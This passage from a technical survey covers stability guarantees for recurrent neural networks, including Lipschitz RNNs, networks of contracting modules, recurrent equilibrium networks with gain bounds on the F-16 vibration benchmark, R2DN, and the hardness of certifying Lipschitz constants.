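Training did not require the weights to stay in the stable region, and Erichson and colleagues write that one cannot guarantee they will. They prove only that the eigenvalues of the symmetric parts change slowly when β is close to 1, by an amount proportional to (1 − β)² at each gradient step. In their plots, the weights stayed longer in what they take to be the stable region when β was larger. But the plots track the real parts of the eigenvalues of A and W, which can be negative even when the symmetric part of A has a positive eigenvalue.

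The reported settings suggest that some networks violated the conditions from the start. The 128-unit network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, used β = 0.75 and g = 0.001. By random-matrix theory, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A is typically about 0.005 or more at these initial weights, but both versions of the theorem require it to be negative. Accuracy was also highest with β well below 1, between 0.65 and 0.70 for images read in order and between 0.80 and 0.85 for images with shuffled pixels.

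Stability also depends on the step size. Erichson and colleagues note that a small enough step always preserves the stability of the equation, but they chose the step by tuning and used 0.03 for MNIST. At that step, the slowly shrinking rotation described earlier grows under the Euler method. It shrinks under the midpoint method, which they also tried and which evaluates f twice per step. The two methods gave almost the same accuracy on MNIST.

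### Accuracy and perturbation tests

The Lipschitz RNN was more accurate than most recurrent networks of its time. On MNIST images read one pixel at a time, its best run reached 99.4% accuracy, and 96.3% when the pixels were in a fixed random order. An LSTM with twice as many weights reached 97.3% and 92.7%. The Lipschitz RNN's mean squared error in predicting the next frame of recorded speech was 2.76, about half that of the best earlier network in the comparison.

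In a test of memory, the network read a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection in 32 steps, then received 968 steps of random noise before it had to name the object. It was right 59.0% of the time, while the LSTM managed 11.6%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. The settings help explain this result, because with g = 0.001 and a step of 0.01, the shift −gI removes only about 1% of the state over the 968 steps. Such slow decay also lets the effects of a lasting disturbance build up, as a λ close to 1 does.

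To test robustness, Erichson and colleagues trained three continuous-time networks on MNIST, with each image supplied as 98 groups of eight pixels. The neural ODE and antisymmetric networks both lack the linear part. W is unrestricted in the neural ODE network, while in the antisymmetric network it consists of a rotation and a small shift. The table shows the accuracy under three attacks. Projected gradient descent repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss, while DeepFool looks for the nearest image that the network classifies differently. The last column gives the largest curvature of the loss as a function of the weights.

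| Network | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool, Euclidean norm | DeepFool, largest pixel change | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 88.5% | 69.6% | 44.5% | 0.30 |
| Antisymmetric | 84.7% | 83.4% | 44.3% | 0.24 |
| Lipschitz RNN | 93.0% | 89.2% | 54.1% | 0.14 |

The Lipschitz RNN did best in every test and was less sensitive than the other two to white noise and to randomly blackened or whitened pixels. Its loss has lower curvature, so small changes to the trained weights raise the loss less, at least in the worst direction.

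The Lipschitz RNN was more robust than two related designs, but these results don't show that stability was the cause. Nobody compared a Lipschitz RNN that met the theorem's conditions with one that did not. The attacks ran for only seven iterations, so stronger ones might lower all the scores. The table also doesn't include an LSTM.

### Connecting contracting modules

Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, build a large contracting network from small ones. Their motivation comes from neuroscience, because brain areas exchange a great deal of feedback and yet remain stable. Connecting stable modules does not always give a stable whole. Take two one-unit modules that each obey ḣ = −h on their own, and let each excite the other:

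ḣ₁ = −h₁ + 2h₂, ḣ₂ = −h₂ + 2h₁.

If both units start with the same positive value, they now grow like eᵗ. Reversing the sign of one connection restores stability:

ḣ₁ = −h₁ + 2h₂, ḣ₂ = −h₂ − 2h₁.

To see why, let e₁ and e₂ be the gaps between two copies of this network. The squared distance e₁² + e₂² changes at the rate

−2(e₁² + e₂²) + 4e₁e₂ − 4e₁e₂.

The two connection terms cancel, so the pair contracts with rate 1, as each module does alone. This holds for connections of any strength k, but the Euler version contracts only for steps below 2/(1 + k²). The limit is 0.4 for k = 2 and 0.00005 for k = 200, so simulating a network with strong feedback takes many small steps.

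Modules may contract in different weighted norms. If Pᵢ is the matrix that defines the norm of module i, so that the squared length of a gap e is eᵀPᵢe, Kozachkov and colleagues set the connection from module j to module i to

Lᵢⱼ = Bᵢⱼ − Pᵢ⁻¹BⱼᵢᵀPⱼ.

The matrices Bᵢⱼ can take any values, so this is a direct parameterization, and ordinary gradient training cannot break the guarantee. The whole network contracts at least as fast as its slowest module.

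One-way connections of bounded strength also preserve contraction, but they can amplify errors. Suppose the first module receives no input from the second, and the second obeys ḣ₂ = −h₂ + 200h₁. A gap of 1 in the first module can then produce a gap of up to 74 in the second before both fade. A lasting shift in the first module shifts the second by 200 times as much.

In the experiments, all modules exchanged feedback of the stable kind. The more successful design, the Sparse Combo Net, starts from random modules in which most weights are zero. To check a module, Kozachkov and colleagues replace its weights with their absolute values and test whether the resulting linear system is stable. If it is, the nonlinear module contracts. They then freeze the modules and train only the input layer, the output layer and the connections between modules. The table gives the best test accuracies for images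 read pixel by pixel. S4, a predecessor of Mamba, is a model with a linear recurrence.

| Network | Trained weights | MNIST, in order | MNIST, shuffled | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 68,000 | 97.3% | 92.7% | 59.7% |
| Lipschitz RNN | 134,000 | 99.4% | 96.3% | 64.2% |
| Sparse Combo Net | 130,000 | 99.0% | 96.9% | 65.7% |
| Transformer | 500,000 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 62.2% |
| S4 | 7,900,000 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 91.1% |

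Kozachkov and colleagues report a new record for stable recurrent networks on the last two tasks. The margin on CIFAR-10 is small, since ten runs averaged 64.7% and the worst scored 63.7%. They count the Lipschitz RNN as stable, although its training did not enforce the theorem's conditions. It is fairer to say that the Sparse Combo Net matched the Lipschitz RNN while keeping a guarantee that the Lipschitz RNN lacked. S4 scored much higher than both on CIFAR-10, with about sixty times as many weights.

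Most of the network's accuracy comes from the connections between modules. On shuffled MNIST, a single frozen module of 32 units reached 37.1%, two reached 89.1%, and accuracy levelled off at about 97% as more were added. A version with 24 modules scored 96.7% with the stability constraint on the connections and 47.0% without it. The constraint clearly helped training in this design, but S4 and the transformer also score highly without it, so the task does not require it. Kozachkov and colleagues measured accuracy only on clean images, so they did not test whether the guarantee made the outputs more robust.

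### Sharp conditions for firing-rate and Hopfield networks

The absolute-value test rejects many modules that do in fact contract. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, derive less restrictive conditions for two standard models:

- Firing-rate network: ḣ = −h + φ(Wh + Ux)
- Hopfield network: ḣ = −h + Wφ(h) + Ux

In these equations, φ is the activation function, applied to each coordinate. A matrix W passes the test for one model exactly when its transpose passes the test for the other, so we need to describe only the firing-rate case.

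Earlier conditions often assumed only that the slope of φ lies between −1 and 1. For tanh, ReLU and the logistic function it lies between 0 and 1, because these functions never decrease. If Δz is a change in a unit's input and Δy the resulting change in its output, this means that Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0. Gokhale and colleagues add up these inequalities over all units, with a positive weight for each, and ask when the sum implies contraction. The network contracts with rate c if there are a positive definite matrix P, which defines the norm, and a diagonal matrix Q of positive weights such that

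(P + WᵀQ)Q⁻¹(P + QW) ≤ 4(1 − c)P,

meaning that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. A change of variables turns this into a linear matrix inequality.

In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, an extended version of the work, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) explain that the test is "sharp" only in the sense that no tighter condition follows from this way of combining the slope inequalities. A network may fail it and still contract. Determining exactly whether a fixed weighted norm works for every allowed activation would require checking all 2ⁿ combinations of slopes 0 and 1 for n units, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units, while the sharp test takes only polynomial time. The paper also gives a rule for joining contracting controllers to contracting estimators.

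Centorrino, Gokhale and colleagues (2023) proved in *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights* that a network with a symmetric weight matrix W contracts if the largest eigenvalue α of W is below 1, however negative the other eigenvalues are. When α is positive, the contraction rate is 1 − α. The new conditions recover this earlier result. No weaker condition on the eigenvalues can guarantee contraction, because a network with φ(z) = z is unstable when α exceeds 1.

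Gokhale and colleagues prove that the set of allowed weights is larger when the activation is known to be increasing. They don't quantify the difference, but simple cases give an idea of its size.

| Weights | Slopes between −1 and 1 | Slopes between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit with weight w | −1 < w < 1 | w < 1 |
| Symmetric W | Eigenvalues between −1 and 1 | Eigenvalues below 1 |
| Two units, W with rows (0, −k) and (k, 0) | k between −1 and 1 | k between −2 and 2 |

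In the first two rows, the allowed set goes from bounded to unbounded because an increasing activation cannot turn strong inhibition into excitation. In the third row, the limit on k doubles, and it cannot rise further because Kozachkov and colleagues had shown that no fixed weighted norm works for k ≥ 2.

Much of this gain disappears when the steps are large. An Euler step of Δt = 1 turns the firing-rate network into hₜ = φ(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ), which is the ordinary tanh network when φ is tanh. With one unit, that network contracts only if w lies between −1 and 1, even though tanh is increasing. For w = −5, the continuous-time equation contracts, but its Euler version contracts only for steps below 1/3. For w = −99, the limit is 0.02. Gokhale and colleagues prove in general that any W that satisfies their discrete-time condition also satisfies the continuous-time one.

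A network of firing-rate modules can pass the sharp test only if each module passes on its own or would pass with the direct feedback it receives from its own output. A module such as ḣ = −h + tanh(2h), which stores a bit, fails on its own, so connecting it to other modules cannot produce a network that passes unless some of its output also returns to it directly.

Finally, Gokhale and colleagues give a formula that produces every weight matrix that passes the test, and no others:

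W = 2√(1 − c)·Q^(−1/2)SP^(1/2) − Q⁻¹P,

where S is any matrix with spectral norm at most 1. Simple formulas generate P, Q and S from free numbers, so ordinary training can search the whole allowed set. With one unit, W takes every value up to 1 − c.

They tested the formula on image classifiers that use the resting state of a firing-rate network as an internal layer. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, their classifier reached 78.3% accuracy with 134,000 weights, while monDEQ, an earlier network of the same kind, reached 74.0% with 172,000. With data augmentation, their classifier reached 82.3%, about the same as a monDEQ more than six times its size.

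The larger set of allowed matrices may not explain all of this improvement, because the new classifier also computes W afresh from each image. For any one image, the layer always settles at a single resting state. But a slightly different image produces a different W, and no single constant limits how far the resting state moves relative to the change in the image, so the classifier contracts without having a global gain bound. Gokhale and colleagues chose this design because a network that can react more strongly to some inputs than to others can represent more functions.

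## Recurrent equilibrium networks: stability for every setting of the free parameters

The formula of Gokhale and colleagues turns free parameters into weights that make a network contracting, but the classifier they built with it has no global gain bound. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) introduced a network that can have both contraction and a global gain bound. Before training, the developer chooses either a gain bound γ or contraction alone. Every setting of the free parameters then gives a network with the chosen property, so the guarantee holds at the random starting weights, at every step of training, and even if training ends in a poor fit.

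### A linear system in a loop with an activation function

A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) consists of a linear system, which holds the memory, and a layer of neurons without memory. Write h for the hidden state, h₊ for the next one, x for the input and y for the output. The neurons receive the vector v and return the vector w:

h₊ = Ah + B₁w + B₂x

v = C₁h + D₁₁w + D₁₂x

y = C₂h + D₂₁w + D₂₂x

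w = σ(v)

Each line of the linear part also has a constant vector, which cancels when we compare two copies of the network. The activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately, and its slope lies between 0 and 1.

The matrix D₁₁ feeds the neurons' outputs back to the neurons within the same time step, so w appears on both sides of its own equation:

w = σ(C₁h + D₁₁w + D₁₂x).

This is the implicit layer, which gives the network depth. A solution w is an equilibrium of the loop, hence the network's name. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on the ones before it, and a computer can evaluate them in order. Revay and colleagues call such a REN acyclic. A feed-forward network with any number of layers has this form, with the weights between its layers as blocks of D₁₁. With a full D₁₁, the neurons depend on one another in circles, and the computer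 has to solve for w at every time step. Revay and colleagues use an iterative solver for this and compute the gradients by differentiating the equation instead of the solver's steps.

An implicit equation may have several solutions or none. For a single ReLU neuron, w = max(0, 2w − 1) has the solutions 0 and 1, while w = max(0, 2w + 1) has no solution. One neuron always has exactly one solution if its feedback weight is below 1. For many neurons, it is enough that some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes

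2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ

positive definite. A symmetric matrix H is positive definite if zᵀHz is above 0 for every nonzero vector z. A REN never needs a separate check of this condition, because the contraction inequality below includes it.

When B₁ = 0, the neurons don't affect the state, and A can be the matrix of any stable linear system. Manchester and colleagues regard this as a natural requirement for a set of stable models. The limit on the spectral norm doesn't meet this requirement because it excludes some stable matrices, such as the earlier two-unit example. RENs also include models with a fixed nonlinearity before or after a linear system. But every contracting REN contracts in one fixed weighted norm, so it cannot store a bit indefinitely.

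### What known slopes add

A one-unit network shows why it helps to know the slopes of σ:

h₊ = 0.5h + bσ(ch), with bc = −1.2.

Adding the sizes gives 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, which is greater than 1, so this test cannot show that the network contracts. But σ multiplies a gap by some slope s between 0 and 1, so one update multiplies the gap between two states by 0.5 − 1.2s, which lies between −0.7 and 0.5. The network therefore contracts with λ = 0.7. Adding sizes proves contraction only when bc is between −0.5 and 0.5, while using the slopes proves it for any bc between −1.5 and 0.5.

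With many neurons, there are too many combinations of slopes to check one by one. Revay and colleagues avoid this with the same inequality that Gokhale and colleagues use for increasing activations. If Δv is the gap between a neuron's inputs in two copies of the network and Δw the gap between its outputs, it reads

Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0.

Engineers call it an incremental quadratic constraint, incremental because it concerns the difference between two copies, and quadratic because it contains products of two gaps. To see it at work, take b = −1.2 and c = 1 in the one-unit network, so that Δv = Δh and Δh₊ = 0.5Δh − 1.2Δw. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

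Δh₊² + 1.68Δw(Δh − Δw) = 0.49Δh² − 0.24(Δh − Δw)².

By the constraint, 1.68Δw(Δh − Δw) is never negative, and subtracting a square cannot raise the right-hand side. Hence Δh₊² is at most 0.49Δh², which again gives λ = 0.7. The proof requires only the weight on the constraint, 1.68, and not a particular slope. Finding such weights is the main task in larger networks.

### The matrix inequality

For a whole REN, each neuron contributes one constraint with its own positive weight. Collect the weights in the diagonal matrix Λ, and let P be the positive definite matrix that defines the norm. The network contracts if

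Δh₊ᵀPΔh₊ + 2ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw) < ΔhᵀPΔh

for all gaps Δh and Δw that are not both zero. Here Δh₊ = AΔh + B₁Δw and Δv = C₁Δh + D₁₁Δw, because both copies receive the same input. Substituting these leaves a quadratic expression in Δh and Δw, so the condition holds exactly when a certain symmetric matrix is positive definite. The strict inequality guarantees only some contraction factor below 1, which may be 0.9999. To demand a particular factor, one multiplies ΔhᵀPΔh by λ², as *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* does.

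The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It lets each neuron's slope vary independently, although all neurons share one activation function. Revay and colleagues note that the stronger constraints engineers use for repeated nonlinearities generally do not hold here, because two neurons may operate at different points on the activation curve and so respond differently to the same difference in input.

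If the weights are known, the matrix depends linearly on P and Λ, so convex optimisation can search for both. The same search can certify a network after training. During training the weights are unknown too, and the condition contains products of unknowns such as AᵀPA and ΛC₁. Revay and colleagues remove these products by using a redundant description of the same network. They multiply the equation for h₊ by an invertible matrix E and the equation for v by Λ, then treat EA, EB₁, ΛC₁ and ΛD₁₁ as the unknowns. They also write P, the matrix that defines the norm, as EᵀG⁻¹E, where G is a new positive definite matrix.

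One product remains, EᵀG⁻¹E itself. For any E,

EᵀG⁻¹E ≥ E + Eᵀ − G,

because the difference between the two sides is (E − G)ᵀG⁻¹(E − G), which is never negative. Replacing the left side by the right makes the condition stricter in general, but no network is lost, since choosing E = G makes the two sides equal. The result is a linear matrix inequality. It requires a symmetric matrix H with three rows and three columns of blocks to be positive definite, and each block is linear in the unknowns. The table shows the blocks. Its last column solves for the weights, using two further matrices S₁ and S₂ that can take any values.

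| Block of H | What it must equal | Weights it gives |
|---|---|---|
| H₃₃ | G | G = H₃₃ |
| H₁₁ | E + Eᵀ − G | E = ½(H₁₁ + H₃₃ + S₁ − S₁ᵀ) |
| H₃₁ | EA | A = E⁻¹H₃₁ |
| H₃₂ | EB₁ | B₁ = E⁻¹H₃₂ |
| H₂₁ | −ΛC₁ | C₁ = −Λ⁻¹H₂₁ |
| H₂₂ | 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ | D₁₁ = I − ½Λ⁻¹(H₂₂ + S₂ − S₂ᵀ) |

The diagonal blocks of a positive definite matrix are themselves positive definite. H₂₂ therefore ensures that the implicit layer has exactly one solution, and H₁₁ and H₃₃ together ensure that E is invertible.

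### From free numbers to weights

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) had already used an inequality of this kind in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, but as a constraint that the weights had to satisfy throughout training, which is practical only for fairly small networks. Their design has no implicit layer, so D₁₁ = 0 and the block H₂₂ equals 2Λ. This block must be diagonal, so H cannot be an arbitrary positive definite matrix. The implicit layer removes this restriction, so the weights can be trained without the constraint.

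To build a REN, start with any square matrix X and form

H = XᵀX + εI,

where ε is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. For every nonzero vector z, zᵀHz equals ‖Xz‖² + ε‖z‖², which is above 0, so H is positive definite whatever X contains. Then choose any S₁ and S₂, and make Λ positive by taking its diagonal entries to be exponentials of free numbers. Finally, split H into blocks and read off the weights from the table. B₂, C₂, D₁₂, D₂₁ and D₂₂ remain completely free, because they play no part in contraction. Apart from the small ε, this direct parameterization reaches every network that satisfies the inequality.

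The one-unit example comes from the matrix X with rows (1, −1, 0.5), (0, 1, −0.7) and (0, 0, 0.51). If we ignore ε and round the entries, H has rows (1, −1, 0.5), (−1, 2, −1.2) and (0.5, −1.2, 1). With Λ = 1, the table gives E = 1, A = 0.5, B₁ = −1.2, C₁ = 1 and D₁₁ = 0, so the network is h₊ = 0.5h − 1.2σ(h).

Suppose a training step now changes the −0.7 in X to −3. This makes H₃₂ almost three times as large, but it also raises H₃₃ from 1 to 9.5 and E from 1 to 5.3, and the formulas divide by E. The new network is h₊ = 0.10h − 0.67σ(h), which multiplies gaps by a number between −0.57 and 0.10, so gaps still shrink without any projection or check.

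Ordinary gradient training adjusts X and the other free parameters through these formulas. This has made RENs attractive in fields such as flight control, where *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses them.

### Adding a gain bound

A gain bound needs a version of the inequality in which the inputs of the two copies differ by Δx and the outputs by Δy. Write V for the squared length ΔhᵀPΔh before the update and V₊ for its value afterwards. Revay and colleagues require that

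V₊ − V + 2ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw) ≤ γ‖Δx‖² − (1/γ)‖Δy‖².

The constraint term is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. If both copies start from the same state, V starts at 0. V can't end below 0, so summing the inequality over all steps shows that the right-hand sides total at least 0. The sum of ‖Δy‖² is therefore at most γ² times the sum of ‖Δx‖², which is the definition of a gain bound. The bound holds for inputs of any length.

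This requirement also becomes a linear matrix inequality. If D₂₂ = 0, it amounts to requiring that H stay positive definite after one subtracts (1/γ)KᵀK, where K is a matrix made up of the input and output weights. The direct parameterization simply adds the same amount in advance:

H = XᵀX + εI + (1/γ)KᵀK.

Large input or output weights make KᵀK large, and a small γ makes it larger still, which increases E. Training adjusts EB₂ instead of B₂, so a larger E weakens the input's effect on the state. A later version of the method allows a direct connection D₂₂ from input to output, and the formula keeps the norm of D₂₂ below γ.

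A REN without a chosen γ still has some finite gain bound. Its H is strictly positive definite, and (1/γ)KᵀK shrinks towards zero as γ grows, so H − (1/γ)KᵀK is also positive definite once γ is large enough. The γ required can be large, however. It is at least 2,000 for the earlier example, h₊ = 0.5h + 1000x with output y = h. The contraction formulas permit this example because they leave B₂ free.

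A network whose output doesn't depend on its input satisfies any upper bound on the gain. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) adds a lower bound, so that any change in the input sequence changes the output sequence by at least a fixed fraction of the size of the input change. This makes the network invertible. The inverse has an explicit formula and is a network of the same type.

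### The F-16 vibration benchmark

To create the benchmark, engineers attached a shaker to the wing of an F-16 fighter and recorded the accelerations at three points on the structure, which a model has to predict. The seven recordings have different amplitudes, and in each one a sum of many sine waves drove the shaker. Revay and colleagues trained on four of the recordings and tested on the other three.

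They compared RENs with 75 state coordinates and 150 neurons to an LSTM with 170 units and a plain recurrent network with 340 units. Each model had about 118,000 trainable parameters. With a full D₁₁, the REN's parameters determine only a little over 50,000 weights, because many settings of X, S₁, S₂ and Λ give the same network. Matching the number of trainable parameters therefore doesn't give the REN a larger network at run time.

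The test error is the length of the error sequence as a percentage of the length of the measured output sequence. To measure sensitivity, Revay and colleagues used gradient ascent to search for two input sequences and a shared starting state that maximize the change in output divided by the change in input. The largest ratio they found is a lower bound on the true gain, and the table lists it beside the guaranteed upper bound.

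| Guaranteed bound γ | Acyclic REN: largest gain found | Acyclic REN: test error | Full REN: largest gain found | Full REN: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% | 9.1 | 30.3% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% | 17.1 | 26.8% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 21.8% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% | 44.6 | 19.9% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% | 57.9 | 19.3% |
| None chosen | 91.0 | 16.2% | 85.3 | 16.8% |

For bounds γ up to 40, the attacks reached between 85% and 92% of the guaranteed value, so the true gain of these networks lies in a narrow range. This is rare for neural networks, because proved bounds are often far above what attacks can achieve. The attacks reached about 75% of the bound at γ = 60 and about 60% at γ = 100. At these larger bounds, the attacks may have missed the worst perturbation, or the true gain of the trained networks may be below the bound.

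Greater robustness comes with larger errors on this benchmark. Choosing γ = 40 cuts the largest gain found in the acyclic REN from 91 to 37 and raises the error from 16.2% to 20.1%. Choosing γ = 10 cuts the gain to 8.8 but almost doubles the error. A likely reason is the aircraft's response, which Manchester and colleagues describe as highly resonant, meaning it strongly amplifies vibrations at certain frequencies. A model with a low gain bound can't reproduce strong amplification, however well it is trained.

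The RENs with loose bounds had a slightly lower test error than the LSTM and were typically about a tenth as sensitive as the plain recurrent network. In one comparison, Revay and colleagues attacked four models with input changes of total size below 0.05 and found gains of 980, 290, 37 and 8.6. The two unconstrained networks had the two largest gains. At those gains, a change of 0.05 in the input sequence moves the output sequence by 49 in the most sensitive model and by 0.43 in the least sensitive one.

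Attacks alone can't prove that one network is more robust than another, because the search may have worked better on one of them. But the certificates prove that every REN in the table with a chosen γ has a true gain of at most 100. These RENs are therefore more robust than a network on which an attack found a gain of 290, since that network's true gain must be at least 290. For the REN with no chosen γ, 91 is only the gain that the attack found, so the evidence that this REN is more robust than the LSTM is weaker.

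Within each column of the table, the networks share the same design and training and differ only in γ, so the fall in sensitivity from 91 to 8.8 is an effect of the constraint. The tests of the Lipschitz RNN did not include such a comparison.

Revay and colleagues ran the same comparison on a second benchmark, an electronic circuit with large random disturbances in the training data. The RENs were about 1% as sensitive as the plain recurrent network. On test signals, the plain network's output had sharp, erratic jumps, which a small gain bound rules out.

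The implicit layer was worth including for the F-16 data. The robust network of 2020, which lacks it, had a higher error at similar gain bounds. Without a chosen γ, its error was 24%, compared with 16% for the acyclic REN. The acyclic REN also had a lower error than the REN with a full D₁₁ at every γ, although Revay and colleagues don't consider this difference significant.

A gain bound can lower the error even on clean data. Manchester and colleagues describe an experiment in which the implicit layer classified handwritten MNIST digits without a hidden state. Adding a gain bound lowered the error on unperturbed images, probably by reducing overfitting. Under attacks of size 5, bounded networks had an error of around 15%, while the other designs misclassified 50% to 60% of the images. A digit keeps its class under small changes, so low sensitivity suits this task better than modelling a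 resonant aircraft wing, whose response depends much more strongly on the input.

### Estimating the state of a physical system

Contraction does not usually guarantee correct outputs, but Revay and colleagues prove that it can when the network is an observer of a physical system. Suppose the network's update returns exactly the true next state when given the true state and the current measurement. The system's real trajectory is then also a trajectory of the network. Because the network contracts, its estimate converges to the true state from any starting guess.

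A trained network satisfies this only approximately. If its update misses the true next state by at most ρ, the miss acts like a disturbance at every step, and the estimation error eventually stays below

Kρ/(1 − λ),

where K accounts for the weighted norm, as before. With K = 2, λ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.001, this limit is 0.04.

Revay and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated reaction–diffusion equation of a kind used to model combustion. The state was 51 values along a line. The observer received the value at the ends, which was a known input, and one measurement from the middle. The network learned to predict the next state from 100,000 simulated steps. Starting from a completely wrong guess, its estimate quickly approached the true state and then followed it. A second simulation of the equation, started from the same wrong guess but without measurements, did not converge to the first one.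 The system is therefore not contracting by itself, and the observer's estimate converged because of the measurement.

The proof needs a ρ that covers every state the system can reach, but training reveals the errors only on sampled states. The proof also assumes noise-free measurements. With noise, the network's sensitivity to its input also matters.

### Smaller and faster versions

A REN can be too slow for a small device that has to respond in real time. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* shortens the state vector of a trained REN without re-optimising the certificate. It restricts the state to a subspace and, after every update, projects the result back onto it. If the projection is perpendicular in the norm defined by P, it can't widen the gap between two states in that norm, so the smaller network keeps the original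 contraction rate and γ.

In a test on a randomly generated REN with γ = 2, reducing the state from 100 coordinates to 10 changed the output by less than a tenth of its size. The gains measured between pairs of random inputs stayed below 2 for every reduced size, as the theorem guarantees. The method does not remove neurons, so the implicit layer stays the same size.

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, remove the implicit layer instead. Their robust recurrent deep network (R2DN), described in a paper they revised in 2026, sets D₁₁ to zero and replaces the activation function by a whole feed-forward network φ with Lipschitz constant 1:

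w = φ(v).

The stability proof tracks a gap around the loop, starting with the feed-forward network, which turns a gap in v into a gap in w that is no larger. If the linear system turns any sequence of gaps in w into a sequence of gaps in v with a smaller norm, then the gap shrinks on every trip around the loop. Engineers call this the small-gain theorem. The linear system needs its own direct parameterization, which follows the same pattern of forming XᵀX + εI, adding terms for the loop's input and output weights, and reading off the blocks. Several existing designs with Lipschitz constant 1 can serve as φ, including convolutional networks and some relatives of transformers.

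The small-gain theorem uses only sizes, so it may seem to give up the advantage of known slopes. Applied directly to h₊ = 0.5h − 1.2σ(h), it fails, because the linear part has a gain of 1.2/(1 − 0.5) = 2.4 from w to v. But one can write the same network as

h₊ = −0.1h − 0.6φ(h), with φ(h) = 2σ(h) − h.

The slope of φ lies between −1 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The linear part now has a gain of 0.6/(1 − 0.1) = 0.67, so the test succeeds. Even adding up sizes now gives the correct contraction factor, 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Barbara and colleagues argue more generally that the condition is less restrictive than it looks, because training adjusts the linear system and φ together and can divide the dynamics between them so that the test succeeds.

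They compared R2DNs with acyclic RENs that had a similar number of trainable parameters, on an RTX 5090 graphics processor. The tasks included the F-16 benchmark, the reaction–diffusion observer and two image collections read pixel by pixel. The table gives the average time to run each trained network, per time step for the first three tasks and per image for the last two.

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speed-up |
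|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibration | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4 times |
| Observer | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0 times |
| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7 times |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5 times |

On the image tasks, the REN took 287 µs per pixel for MNIST, with 152 neurons, and 153 µs for CIFAR-10, with 78. Its running time is almost proportional to the number of neurons because the computer evaluates them one after another, which leaves most of the GPU idle. The R2DN took about 10.5 µs per pixel on both tasks because it evaluates the neurons within each layer in parallel. The R2DN's speed advantage should therefore grow with the size of the network. It would probably be smaller on a CPU, which handles the REN's sequential calculation more efficiently.

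The R2DN also has more neurons for the same number of weights. A full implicit layer with k neurons needs about k² weights, while k neurons arranged in L layers need about k²/L. When Barbara and colleagues fitted both designs to a one-dimensional test function, running time increased much more with accuracy for the REN than for the R2DN.

The R2DN was about as accurate as the REN on most tasks. It did slightly worse on the F-16 benchmark and on CIFAR-10, and better as an observer. Barbara and colleagues have not determined which kinds of nonlinear behaviour each design captures better.

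Barbara and colleagues also give formulas for an R2DN with a chosen γ. These set the direct connection D₂₂ to zero, which may make it harder to fit data under a tight bound. But all the networks in their experiments were contracting models without a chosen γ, and they did not attack any of them. The results show that an R2DN can replace a contracting REN with much less computation. Whether it matches the REN's trade-off between error and sensitivity on the F-16 data remains untested.

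## Certifying a trained network: a water-tank model bounded by semidefinite programming

A REN can have a gain bound before training starts. For a network trained without such a bound, engineers have to compute one from the finished weights, and the calculation does not make the network less sensitive.

### Loose bounds and hard problems

The simplest calculation treats the steps as layers and multiplies their spectral norms. The product is a valid upper bound, but it assumes that every layer's input lies in the direction that layer stretches most. For the two-unit tanh network from the discussion of norms, whose matrix has norm 2.12, the bound over ten steps allows a gap between two states to grow 1,800-fold, when the gap actually shrinks to at most 4% of its initial size.

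Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured how much the product of the layers' norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant. They used feed-forward networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough for a grid search to come close to the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search found 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid search found 17. A refined method that bounds neighbouring layers in pairs gave 2,463 for the ten-layer network, still more than a hundred times the grid-search value.

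Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly takes too long in general, because a layer of n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of slopes, each with its own sensitivity. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This result applies to recurrent networks too, since a ReLU recurrent network run for a single step is a two-layer network. The proof also works for tanh, because it only needs slopes that can get arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

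Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that, for two common ways of measuring distance, it is hard to get within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that approximation within any factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. It also proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that the running time is a power of the network's size with an exponent that must grow with the number of inputs, which limits how much having few inputs helps. All these theorems concern the worst case, so an efficient method may still give a close bound for the networks people actually train.

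### How RNN-SDP works

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, propose such a method, called RNN-SDP. It adapts a technique for feed-forward networks from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The network has the usual tanh update and a linear output layer.

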